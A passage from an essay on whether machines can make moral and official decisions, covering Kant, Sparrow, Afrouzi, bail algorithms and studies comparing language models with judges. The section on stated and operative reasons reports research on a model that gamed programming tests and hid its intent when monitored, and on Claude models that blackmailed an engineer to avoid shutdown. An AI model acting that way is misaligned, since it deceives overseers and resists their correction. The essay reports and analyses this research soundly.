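For Schönecker, reason rather than feeling decides what is right, by testing whether a maxim could be a law for everyone, and he thinks a computer could run a version of this test. But a computer that correctly ruled out false promises would be like someone reading the rules of a club they don't belong to, who can work out what the rules require without feeling bound by them.

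Schönecker argues that computers feel nothing, using the philosopher Frank Jackson's story about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like, so a complete physical description leaves something out. Schönecker adds that we can know everything about what a computer is made of and how it works, and that there is nothing it is like to be one.

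Mary's story seems to count against that last step. If a full description of a brain leaves out what its owner feels, a full description of a computer might leave out a feeling too. Engineers who know every circuit can't infer from that whether the computer feels anything.

Schönecker admits that if minds evolved out of matter, a mind could in principle arise in a computer. He thinks this very unlikely, because computers are primitive compared with even a single living cell, and he sees no more reason to think a computer has a mind than to think a sewing machine does. That may be reasonable, but it makes his argument depend on how complex machines are, which engineers can change.

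Kant's own theory raises a problem for the role of feeling. He described holy beings, such as God, who have no desires that conflict with morality. They never experience the moral law as a command, so they don't need the feeling of respect, yet their wills are perfectly good. A machine without temptations might seem to resemble them. Schönecker replies that a computer, unlike a holy being, doesn't will anything, because acts of will are about something and a computer's states aren't, although he notes that philosophers dispute this. His reply makes the argument depend on whether a machine can have a will instead of whether it can feel.

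### Decisions that belong to someone

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) thinks that engineers who hope to build moral machines have misunderstood ethics. Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow imagines a man called Adam, whose father is in a coma. If the doctors stop treatment, the father will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they do all they can, he will probably live another ten years in worse health. Adam can't decide, so he consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists. He does what it suggests and sleeps soundly. Sparrow compares him with Brian, who uses an app to work out mortgage repayments, and Charles, who lets a garage diagnose his car. Adam's thinking seems shallow, but nobody would say that about Brian or Charles.

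Sparrow argues that anyone with the right skills could do Brian's sum, whereas Adam's decision is essentially his own. If it turns out badly, any remorse Adam feels will be about what he did, whatever the app suggested. (Moral deference raises related worries about officials who follow a system's outputs.) Sparrow infers that a machine can't make moral decisions, because we can't make sense of guilt blighting its life or forgiveness transforming it.

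He also thinks the weight of moral advice depends on who gives it. The same sentence can be profound from someone who has lived through a dilemma and banal when printed on a tea towel. A machine has no such experience, and no face or body that would let people tell real remorse from an imitation.

Adam's case is persuasive partly because the patient is his father. Public offices try to remove ties like that. If Carla is on holiday, a colleague decides the late form, and nobody thinks the question has changed. If the claimant were Carla's own brother, she would have to hand the file to someone else. Carla might feel remorse for years if a wrongful refusal led to an eviction, and it would be odd to expect that of software. But the claimant deserves the waiver because of what happened to the brother, and would deserve it even from an official who never regretted anything. Claimants also seldom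 see the person who wrote their refusal letter or know that person's history, and a good reason for refusal doesn't become worse when they learn who wrote it.

Sparrow allows that a machine might one day have a place in people's lives that made its remorse believable, but he suspects it would then be unclear whether it was still a machine. This comes close to making his conclusion true by definition. His argument is more useful for showing who is responsible now. If machines can't make moral decisions, the agency's designers and managers make all of them, including those about claimants they never imagined.

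### The syntax monster

*John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* argues that AI judges would be unacceptable even if they were conscious and understood every word they wrote. Ebrahimi Afrouzi imagines two creatures. The first, a Martian borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, knows the position of every particle and can predict the ink marks on every future court ruling. The second, the syntax monster, lives in a world where the patterns in existing texts determine all later ones. It studies those patterns, including the ones in the parties' briefs, and predicts each ruling word for word.

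Suppose people make the monster a judge, and it rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. When Tom asks why, the only true explanation the monster can give is that certain strings of characters regularly appear with certain others. Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably laugh and walk away, because he was asking for a justification for the payment, or at least an attempt at one. The ruling contains justifications, since the monster predicted those too, but they aren't the basis of its decision.

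Afrouzi deliberately sets a low standard, which requires a judge to have reasons but not good ones. A judge who applies rules mechanically can answer "because there is a rule", and even a tyrant who cites a whim has given the right kind of answer. Afrouzi argues that no AI system of the familiar data-driven kind can meet even this standard, because all of them base their outputs on correlations.

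The legal scholar Eugene Volokh disagrees. He thinks that if an AI judge writes persuasive opinions, it doesn't matter how it reached the results. Afrouzi replies that in many cases several results are defensible, or nobody knows which is right, and a result is then right partly because it came from a process people can defend. A court could have a human judge check each ruling from scratch, but that would make the AI's ruling redundant.

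Jury verdicts are a harder problem for Afrouzi, because juries don't give reasons, and the jurors may have had different ones. Afrouzi calls this objection powerful and tentatively suggests that each juror has a reason for their vote, even if the verdict as a whole has none. On this view, a decision must be made for a real reason, but that reason doesn't have to be published.

### Correlation and reasoning

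Carla's decision can also be described causally, since her brain obeys physical laws, and nobody thinks this shows that she had no reason for it. It is therefore unclear why describing a system as a detector of correlations should show that the system had no reason for its decision.

One of Afrouzi's two replies is that the comparison proves too much, because if causes excluded reasons, human judges would have no reasons either, and that would be no argument for replacing them with machines. But this misreads the objector, who assumes that Carla does have reasons and concludes that a complete causal description doesn't prevent anything from having them.

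Afrouzi's better reply is that the comparison confuses two levels. Brain cells correspond to the electrical activity in a computer's circuits. Carla's reasoning corresponds to the statistical process that this activity produces, and Afrouzi thinks that even at this higher level there is only correlation.

Whether a machine trained on correlations can do more than reproduce them depends on the machine. Suppose engineers train two networks to add by showing them millions of sums and adjusting them after each error. One network stores the sums and guesses the answer to a new one from the most similar sum it has stored. The other has developed a way of carrying digits, and gets sums right that are unlike any in its training. Both were trained on correlations, but only the second adds. To tell which network is which, someone would have to try new sums or look inside, because the engineers trained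 both the same way.

Kant held that human actions have prior causes when considered as events in nature, but are free when considered as the work of reason. Schönecker argues that computers can't have practical reason in Kant's sense because the laws of physics determine what they do. But on Kant's view natural causes also determine human behaviour, so a Kantian needs a further reason to regard people's actions, but not those of machines, as free.

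Functionalists have a general account of when the second description is true. They hold that something is a belief or a reason because of the role it plays, whatever it is made of. Carla treats the brother's illness as a reason if it moves her towards granting the waiver and she would have decided differently had he been well. She should also give it less weight if she learns that a neighbour offered to post the form, and apply the same thought to someone who nursed a foster mother. If something inside a machine played the same role, a functionalist would say the machine had the reason too.

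Afrouzi accepts that functionalism may be true, but denies that an AI system and a judge do the same job. He is right about the syntax monster, because if judges started to overlook a statute, it would predict rulings that overlooked the statute, while a judge who asked what the law required might notice the mistake. He is also right about the late-form system, which estimates what past caseworkers, including Ana, would have done, whereas Carla asks whether the claimant had good cause.

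But Afrouzi's conclusion covers all data-driven AI, because he thinks such systems only predict what people would do or regard as correct. Chess programs are a counterexample. They beat the best human players, so they can't merely be predicting which moves people would choose. Developers can train them on the results of games instead.

Moral questions have no clear test of success like checkmate in chess, so anyone training a machine to answer them has to rely on human judgements somewhere. That makes Afrouzi's claim more plausible for judges than for chess. Still, some students who learn from their teachers' marks end up correcting the teacher. Afrouzi calls an AI judge with a genuine rationale "purely fictional", but he can't establish this by defining AI as prediction, because whether training could produce such a judge depends on what machines can learn.

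### Stated and operative reasons

A language model might read the claimant's note, write that nursing a dying man who has no other carer is good cause, and grant the waiver. The reason it wrote, its stated reason, may differ from the operative reason, which is whatever actually led to the decision.

Developers often have a model write out its reasoning before it answers. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at the AI company OpenAI studied a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. It often wrote in its reasoning that it meant to cheat. When the researchers penalised it for writing this, it learned to hide its intent and went on cheating. They advise developers not to apply strong pressure of this kind to a model's written reasoning.

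A housing agency could accidentally get the same result by training a model never to mention postcodes. The refusal letters would stop mentioning them, but postcodes might still affect who got a waiver. This supports Afrouzi's suspicion that the reasons given in an AI ruling may not be its basis. It doesn't show that written reasons never matter, because the model that cheated had often disclosed its cheating before the penalty was introduced.

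Other research suggests that training on moral reasons can change what a model does. The AI company Anthropic tested its Claude models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. One model did so up to 96 per cent of the time, according to an Anthropic passage reproduced in skybrian-links' *Teaching Claude why*. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, then trained models on conversations in which the model advised a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or escaping oversight. This training cut the models' own misconduct in the fictional scenarios to about zero. Training directly on scenarios like the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits.

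Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that blackmail fell from 22 to 3 per cent when the training responses included ethical deliberation, but only to 15 per cent when the same responses left it out. Three million tokens (word fragments) of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of imitation test scenarios.

For a functionalist, part of having a reason is being able to apply a consideration from someone else's dilemma to one's own. The results so far count against the idea that these models only match new situations to similar old ones. But they don't show that a model avoids blackmail because blackmail is wrong, since the training may have given it a general habit of behaving like a good assistant. Studies in which people rate machines' moral answers can't settle this either, because the raters see only the verdict and the stated reason.

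People's stated reasons are unreliable too. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned its position when explaining their choice. Dorobantu and Wilks, in *Moral Orthoses*, argue that machine learning algorithms are ethically inscrutable in much the same way as people. Carla could sincerely write that the brother had nobody else, when she was moved by a memory of her own mother's illness.

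Afrouzi considers the worry that human judges don't know their real reasons, and replies that experience shows people can distinguish much better outcomes from much worse ones. That is a fair defence of human judges, but it concerns outcomes, and Afrouzi's objection to AI judges was that good outcomes aren't enough. A defender of human officials could instead say, surely correctly, that people at least sometimes act on the moral reasons they give. But the agency can't tell from Carla's letter whether she did so in this case.

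### From "autonomous" to "human"

If no existing machine can make a moral judgement, an argument from moral autonomy can favour officials because they have a capacity that machines lack. Their being human matters to this argument only as long as nothing else has that capacity.

Kant wrote about rational beings in general, including holy beings who weren't human. Ulgen (2017), in *Kantian Ethics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, calls Kant's ethics "human-centric", but none of the four features of rational agency that Ulgen finds in Kant is specific to humans. They are the capacity to understand and reason, the capacity to set universal moral rules and be subject to them, practical reasoning, and the capacity to reflect and deliberate. Gudmunsen quotes the philosopher John Searle's remark that a machine can obviously think, since "we are precisely such machines". Searle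 rejected the idea that running a program is enough for thought, so even someone who agrees with him on that can accept that some kind of machine might think.

The defender of discretion therefore also needs the premise that only humans are morally autonomous to conclude that a human should decide. That premise may well be true today, but that could change. AI Impacts argues that a machine with general abilities would have to make its own moral judgements to be good, which gives developers a reason to try to build a machine that can. Benossi and Bernecker, in *A Kantian Perspective on Robot Ethics*, think that robots are very unlikely to become moral agents in Kant's sense, and that it is permissible for people to prevent it. If governments prevented it, the premise might stay true, but only because people had chosen to keep it true.

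A morally autonomous machine would also create problems for the agency that owned it. It might refuse instructions on grounds of conscience, as Kant's clergyman could. It might have moral claims of its own, perhaps including a claim not to be made to process late forms. Purves and colleagues concede that a machine with human moral judgement would raise deeply troubling questions. These could be good reasons not to build or use one, but they concern the machine's interests and people's control over it, and don't show that the claimant would receive a worse kind of judgement.

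If a machine of this kind considered every note while Ana kept refusing people without reading theirs, the argument from moral autonomy would favour the machine. Anyone who still wanted Ana to decide would need a different reason, such as that she is a fellow citizen or that she could lose her own home.

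## How automated and human decisions compare in practice

In the hypothetical late-form example, the system agrees with a panel of senior adjudicators in 95 cases out of 100, and caseworkers do so in 88. The example raised the question of whether human judgement matters even if a machine decides better. But the performance argument also depends on machines actually deciding at least as well as people. Psychologists have compared experts with statistical formulas since the 1950s, and lawyers have recently begun to compare judges with language models.

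The results depend on what the researchers count as a right answer. An agency testing the late-form system could define a right answer in at least four ways, and a bad decision could score well under any of them.

| Standard | What earns the system a point | How a bad decision could score well |
|---|---|---|
| A later event | It refuses someone who is late again next year | A claimant with a long illness has a good excuse both times |
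| Past human decisions | It decides as caseworkers did | Most caseworkers made the same mistake |
| The law's text | It applies the rule as the testers read it | The rule has another defensible reading |
| Approval | People who read the decision think it is right | A well-written letter hides a weak reason |

### Experts and formulas

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts with simple statistical rules at predicting such things as whether a student would do well or a prisoner would reoffend. In nearly all the studies, the rules did at least as well as the experts. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such studies, mostly from medicine and psychology, and found that the rules were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Experts often matched the rules but clearly beat them in only a small minority of studies.

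Meehl described one kind of case in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone knows that the professor has just broken a leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, so that person will predict better. The case of the claimant with the dying brother seems similar, because the brother's illness is a rare fact that outweighs the usual pattern.

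Experts too often think they have found an exception that justifies overriding the formula. Grove and colleagues found that experts did worse relative to formulas when they also had information from an interview, although one might expect interviews to reveal what the formula leaves out. Carla may be right to give the brother's illness more weight than any formula would, but to beat the formula overall, she also has to avoid giving that much weight to details that turn out not to matter.

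### The bail study

American judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court, which made the decision unusually close to a pure prediction. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on New York City records and compared its choices with the judges'.

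The comparison is hard because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains that researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which the data come from the same decisions that the researchers hope to improve. Judges may also have jailed some people because of things the records omit, such as a threat muttered in the courtroom. Those defendants would then be riskier than released defendants with identical records, and an algorithm that released them would do worse than its designers expected.

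Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this problem by relying on the fact that some judges are stricter than others, and that chance largely determines which judge gets a case. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. The researchers can remove the 10 defendants the algorithm rates riskiest from the lenient judge's 90. They know what the remaining 80 did, because the lenient judge released them all. If fewer of these 80 missed court than of the 80 the strict judge released, the algorithm's choice of 10 more defendants to jail was better than the strict judge's.

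The algorithm outperformed the judges. In one simulation, using it cut crime (mainly failure to return to court) by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people jailed, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. These gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities. The simulation had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, so its exact percentages are less certain than the finding that the algorithm ranks defendants better than judges do.

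Other research on New York has reached similar conclusions. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, note that people in general find such predictions very hard, and that even experienced judges find them difficult. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* describes Rambachan's analysis of 758,027 pretrial decisions, which estimates that at least 20 per cent of judges make systematic mistakes about the risk of misconduct. The article infers that algorithms would be 20 per cent more accurate, but that doesn't follow, because we don't know how many defendants those judges' mistakes affect. Rambachan also stressed that replacing judges would not necessarily be an improvement, because that depends on the justice system's goals.

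The bail study also doesn't show that every algorithm courts use is reliable. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants using more than 130 undisclosed variables, and American courts have consulted it about more than a million people. According to *Psychological AI*, COMPAS predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. A housing agency therefore has to test the specific system it is buying rather than rely on the record of algorithms in general.

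### Why good predictions don't settle "good cause"

Before anyone trained the bail algorithm, New York's legislators had decided that judges should consider whether defendants would return to court, so later events could show who had predicted correctly. But no later event can show whether nursing a dying brother was "good cause" for sending a form 41 days late.

An agency could still choose an event, for example by training the system to predict which claimants will be late again and granting waivers to those it predicts will be on time. The claimant whose brother fell ill would probably get a waiver, since the brother can't fall ill again. A claimant with severe depression might be refused one, because the illness is likely to return. Yet depression can be just as good an excuse, even for a claimant who will keep needing it, so the system could treat that claimant unjustly even if it predicted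 lateness perfectly.

Even the bail study leaves a moral question open. The same algorithm could reduce either crime or the number of people in jail, and its better ranking of defendants lets a city pursue either goal with less sacrifice of the other. But predictions alone can't settle which goal the city should prefer. Somebody has to decide how many missed court dates to accept in exchange for one person's freedom.

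Part of a caseworker's decision about a late form is more like a bail decision, because it involves questions of fact. The caseworker has to determine whether the brother existed, whether he was ill in March and whether the hospital letter is genuine. A machine might well answer these questions better than Carla, but the agency would still have to decide whether the facts excuse the delay.

### Agreement with other people's decisions

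When no later event can show whether a decision was right, researchers often compare a system with people who have made the same kind of decision. A system trained to imitate people can do better than they do. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg built statistical models of 29 clinicians who diagnosed patients from personality-test results. The models only imitated the clinicians but were generally more accurate. A model of a person leaves out the small day-to-day variations in how that person applies the same approach.

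Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) found something similar in the earlier working paper on bail, where they also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. They concluded that a key problem was that judges treated irrelevant variation as informative. A late-form system trained on past waivers could therefore beat the average caseworker by ignoring the irrelevant factors that made that caseworker stricter on some days than others. But it could not correct a mistake that most of the caseworkers shared. If they wrongly thought that siblings don't count as close relatives, the system would repeat this mistake more consistently than they had.

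*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges, who each sentenced the offenders in two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. Nobody knew the correct sentences, so the assessment of accuracy depended on the judges' average, which the researchers used as a benchmark. All the models came closer to it than the judges typically did. The researchers suggest that models which beat even this minimal standard are closer to any plausible right answer.

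That would be true of a model that always gave exactly the average sentence. By the equation for noise, its mean squared error can't exceed the judges', whatever the right sentence is. But a model that only comes close to the average can do worse than the judges. Suppose five judges give sentences of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years, and the model gives 10. The model is 2 years from the average of 8, while the judges are 2.4 years from it on average. If the right sentence is 5 years, the model's squared error is 25 and the judges' mean squared error is 17. The model does worse because the judges' average is already too long and the model's sentence is even longer.

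A system can also be more consistent than people without being more impartial. Researchers led by Pekka Santtila at NYU Shanghai had language models act as jurors in sexual assault cases. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors*. *LLMs as Simulated Jurors* reports that the models returned guilty verdicts 21 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for people, and that their decisions varied less. But like people, they were biased against White defendants. Unlike people, they also rated guilt as noticeably more likely when the complainant had reported the assault sooner. Without knowing which defendants were guilty, nobody can tell whether the models returned fewer guilty verdicts because they applied the reasonable doubt standard more strictly or because they rejected too many complainants' accounts.

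The questions engineers ask people can also change the answers the system learns. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) showed online workers 2,000 items in each of four settings: clothes, school meals, dogs and forum comments. In one condition, workers said only whether an item had certain features, such as whether a meal was high in sugar, and the researchers used their answers to work out whether the item broke a rule against those features. In the other condition, workers saw the rule and said whether the item broke it. Twenty people judged each item in each condition.

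Workers' descriptions of the items implied more violations than direct judgments did, even though the two methods should have given the same results because the rule referred only to the features. The gap was below 8 percentage points for clothes and comments but between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. Telling the workers what the descriptions were for didn't remove it. Models trained on the descriptions also found more violations than people did.

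Suppose the housing agency pays people to mark whether each note mentions "a close relative's serious illness" and "no one else able to help", and a program grants a waiver only if both are present. They may answer differently from people who know that a waiver depends on the answer. Balagopalan and colleagues conclude that judging whether someone has broken a rule can't be neatly divided into finding facts and then applying the rule. An agency can still train a system to make such judgements, but it needs to ask people for the judgement it wants.

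### Language models and the law

Posner and Saran have tested whether language models follow the law, using cases that judges had already decided in other researchers' experiments. In *Judge AI* (2026), they began with an appeal that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had given to 31 US federal judges and later to 91 law students. A trial court had convicted a military commander of aiding and abetting atrocities committed by an army he had supported. The main issue on appeal was whether the prosecution had to prove that he specifically directed his help towards those crimes.

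Spamann and Klöhn gave some participants a precedent that supported the conviction and others a precedent against it. They also described the defendant either as a remorseful man who later worked for reconciliation or as an unrepentant one who ridiculed the tribunal. The precedent was legally relevant, but the defendant's later conduct was not supposed to be.

Posner and Saran ran OpenAI's GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions. Like the students, it tended to follow the precedent and ignored the defendant's character. The judges were swayed by his character and not by the precedent. The groups differed most when the precedent supported convicting the sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o upheld his conviction every time, and the judges did so about 40 per cent of the time. Three judges wrote reasons that contradicted their decisions, which GPT-4o never did.

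Posner and Saran also told GPT-4o to decide the same version as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges should consider morality and policy as well as rules. It still upheld the conviction every time, giving realist-sounding reasons for the result the precedent required. They repeated the experiment 14 times with other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and other settings. In 12 of the 14, the model decided more like the students than like the judges, though a few of the newer models responded to sympathy.

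Posner and Saran think that the resemblance to students counts against the models, because few people believe students would make better judges than professionals. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner asked the audience at an April 2026 lecture whether they would want law students to be judges. Most people wouldn't, but their reasons may have nothing to do with how well students follow precedent. Students could be better than professional judges at following precedent and worse at the rest of judging. Similarly, if student nurses washed their hands more reliably than surgeons, they still wouldn't be fit to operate, but the surgeons' poor handwashing would still be a fault.

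The experiment can't show which group decided correctly. The precedent was persuasive, not binding, so the judges were free to reject it, and Posner and Saran accept that no objective standard exists for this case. They also had to give GPT-4o summaries of the longest documents because it couldn't process the full texts.

### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

Posner and Saran's second experiment, reported in *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a newer model and a case with clearer answers, an ordinary dispute that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. A woman is severely injured while a friend is driving, and a court values her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. She can recover all of it if Nebraska law applies, but Kansas law would cap it at $250,000.

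Which law applies depends on where the court sits. Wyoming's rule requires courts to use the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota's standard calls for the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, and Klerman and Spamann treated that as the state where both friends lived. They created eight versions of the case by varying the court, the place of the accident and which friend was more sympathetic. Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 the same materials 25 times for each version and repeated the test with other models.

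| Who decided | Followed the law, as the experimenters read it |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

There were only two possible answers, so the judges did hardly better than chance. GPT-4.1 scored 50 per cent for a different reason. It always chose the state where the friends lived, which was the right answer under the South Dakota standard but not under the Wyoming rule.

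Posner and Saran doubt that the South Dakota standard yields only one right answer. It requires courts to consider several connections, including where the injury happened, and one judge wrote a reasonable opinion explaining why the many links to Kansas outweighed the friends' shared home in Nebraska. If they are right, some of the judges' apparent errors were legitimate uses of discretion, and GPT-5's perfect score under the standard shows only that its answers matched the experimenters' reading of it.

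The Wyoming rule leaves no such room. The judges followed it about 77 per cent of the time, with its four versions weighted equally, and followed the standard 45 per cent of the time. GPT-5 followed the rule every time. It clearly did better than the judges, although they had only 50 minutes and worked without clerks or colleagues.

A wish to do justice can explain only some of the judges' departures from the law. Posner and Saran point out that only 31 per cent of the judges applied the cap, when the law called for it in 46 per cent of their cases. Judges may have thought it unfair to deny a badly injured woman most of her compensation. But in the four versions where, on the experimenters' reading, the law entitled her to the full amount, about a quarter of the judges applied the cap anyway. This took $500,000 from her, so sympathy can't have been their reason. Posner and Saran also suggest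 that judges may simply have been confused, for example about which state she lived in.

"Good cause" resembles the South Dakota standard more than the Wyoming rule. A system like GPT-5 could probably apply "more than 30 days late" without a mistake. It might also decide every carer's case in the same way, but the agency would still have to ask whether it was the right way. Posner said in the lecture that when a case could go either way, he would want a human to "flip the coin so we can argue about it".

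### Law against justice

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, come closest to testing the kind of decision a caseworker makes. They ran six experiments in which following a legal rule conflicted with doing justice in the particular case. They collected about 50,000 decisions from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared them with those of laypeople and legal professionals, including judges.

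People tended to balance law and justice, but the models didn't. The models largely ignored justice when the researchers told them to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to decide by what was just. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents made little difference. Asking the models to consider sympathy or predict what a judge would do made them somewhat less rigid, but they were still far more rigid than people.

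This result is less bad for the claimant than it seems, because a "good cause" clause makes the claimant's circumstances part of the law, and even a strict formalist has to consider them. The result matters more for a flat 30-day deadline with no exceptions, where an official can help the claimant only by departing from the rule. Katz and Zamir's models would probably deny such a claim, while some people would find a way to pay it. Whether those people are better decision-makers depends on whether they have authority to depart from the rule. Kant would have supported denying the claim, but Aristotle might not have.

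The three models are also older than GPT-5, and Posner and Saran's results show how much models can differ. However, the newer models in their experiments followed the law more strictly than most of the older ones, so there is little sign that progress alone will make models balance law and justice as people do. Developers might have to train models to do this, and would first have to decide whose balance to copy.

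Other critics think tests like these measure the wrong thing. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that legitimate legal interpretation takes more than producing words, which people and computers can both do, and that supporters of language models have no plausible account of what else it takes. That may be a good reason to keep human judges, but it doesn't contradict the finding that GPT-5 applied the Wyoming rule more reliably than they did, because a decision can be correct without coming from someone entitled to make it.

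### What readers prefer

University of Copenhagen (2026) describes an experiment in which 16 American law professors wrote 40 questions of the kind that students ask about contract law, and answered some themselves. They then compared answers from colleagues with answers from language models 2,918 times, without knowing which was which, and preferred the model's answer about 75 per cent of the time. The professors were experts and had no obvious reason to favour a machine, so this is strong evidence that models explain contract law well. But explaining the law to students is a different task from making legal decisions about people, such as what happens to somebody's home.

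In 2024 the psychologist Eyal Aharoni and colleagues asked 299 American adults to rate short explanations of why certain acts were morally wrong or acceptable. Without knowing the source, participants rated GPT-4's explanations above those written by people on almost every measure, including virtue and trustworthiness. They could often pick out GPT-4's explanations when later asked, so they may have been responding partly to the style of those explanations.

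The people in that study were not experts. In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o with an expert, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral dilemmas in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. GPT-4o wrote advice on 50 of the dilemmas, and 900 Americans rated its advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

"Good cause" refers partly to what a reasonable person would accept as an excuse, so the approval of several hundred people is better evidence than it may seem. If an agency found that the public considered its system's waiver decisions fairer than its caseworkers', it would have learned something important.

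Readers can approve of a decision that is wrong. In the 1950s many white Americans would have approved of refusing a tenant because of race, and a system trained to please them would have learned to do so. The people who rate advice also lose nothing if it is bad. They judge only what is on the page, so they can't notice that the writer never asked whether someone else could have looked after the brother. A caseworker, unlike a newspaper columnist, can telephone to ask.

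### Human flaws and the case for replacement

Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, criticise the common argument that human decisions are so flawed that replacing or assisting people with machines must be an improvement. They argue that machines decide in a fundamentally different way from people, often retain human bias, and rely too heavily on quantifiable data. They also argue that some of the human traits that cause trouble have great virtues. They don't think human oversight solves the problem, since people often review algorithms' results badly.

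The flaws of one option don't show that another is better. Suppose an agency discovers that Ana, who decides on waivers, refuses them without reading the notes. It replaces her with a system that receives only a code for the type of excuse, so the system doesn't read the notes either. Ana's laziness was a good reason to change something, but it wasn't evidence that the system would be better.

Solove and Matsumi's objection has much less force when someone has compared human and automated decisions directly. Kleinberg and colleagues measured how well both judges and an algorithm predicted, rather than assuming that the algorithm must be better because judges predict badly. Posner and Saran likewise gave language models the cases that judges had decided in the earlier experiments, and compared the results. Solove and Matsumi's worry about countable data also applies less to a language model,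 which can read the claimant's whole note, than to a system that sees only a code.

The argument that human faults and virtues can be linked is harder to dismiss. The openness to a person's story that led judges to favour a sympathetic war criminal may also help Carla understand how nursing a dying man affects someone's life. If so, an agency that removed the fault might lose the virtue too. But this is a claim about how well Carla decides, and it needs testing like any other. The judges who wrongly capped the injured woman's damages showed a human flaw that has no apparent link to a virtue.

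Machines now do better than people at several parts of official decision-making. Well-designed algorithms that use records predict more accurately than judges whether defendants will return to court. The best language models apply a clear legal rule to written facts more reliably than federal judges working under time pressure, and models usually give more consistent answers to the same file. Law professors prefer the models' explanations of contract law to those of other professors. For decisions made up of these tasks, the factual premise of the performance argument is often true if the agency has chosen a good system.

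There is less evidence about "good cause" decisions. None of these experiments had people and machines decide real benefit claims, and all of them supplied a complete file. A caseworker's file is often incomplete, and part of the job is to notice what is missing. The claimant's note might say only "family illness, sorry for the delay". A caseworker who decides on that note alone will probably refuse, but a phone call might reveal that the claimant's brother was dying. A language model could write to the claimant and ask for details, but researchers would have to test whether it does so when it should.

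The housing agency could run such a test itself. It could take 500 late forms, chosen to include rare excuses and uninformative notes, and let both the caseworkers and the system ask claimants for more information. Three senior adjudicators could then decide each case without knowing what anyone else had decided. If all three agreed, the agency could fairly count a different answer as a mistake. If they disagreed, counting mistakes would make little sense, and the agency could instead examine the reasons the caseworkers and the system gave.

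## Whether a human reviewer really decides

An agency that can't tell whether its system or its caseworkers decide better might use both. The system proposes refusals, and no claimant loses a benefit unless a caseworker checks the refusal and agrees. This arrangement can combine the system's accuracy with the moral judgement that defenders of discretion want to keep, but only if the caseworker exercises that judgement. A caseworker like Carla can't do so if she has to sign one refusal a minute.

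### What lawmakers expect of reviewers

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and other official papers that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and most of these concern American tools that score criminal defendants or families reported for child neglect. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input. They suggest that a reviewer should be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information without relying on the system's answer.

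An agency can satisfy the first kind of policy by having someone approve a system's decisions without scrutiny. The second kind assumes that officials know when to override a system, but Green found that most research suggests they don't. People often reject accurate recommendations and follow inaccurate ones. When police in London oversaw a live facial recognition system, they judged three times as many of its matches to be correct as actually were. The third kind of policy relies on remedies that have had disappointing results. In some studies, explanations of a system's output made people trust it more even when it was wrong, and training reduced over-reliance without eliminating it.

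Green thinks the task itself is badly designed. An agency adopts a system because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes. Courts have struggled with this too. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as the scores didn't determine the sentence. Green objects that a score that never changes a sentence is useless. The court could answer that a score might tip a close case without determining it, but it upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

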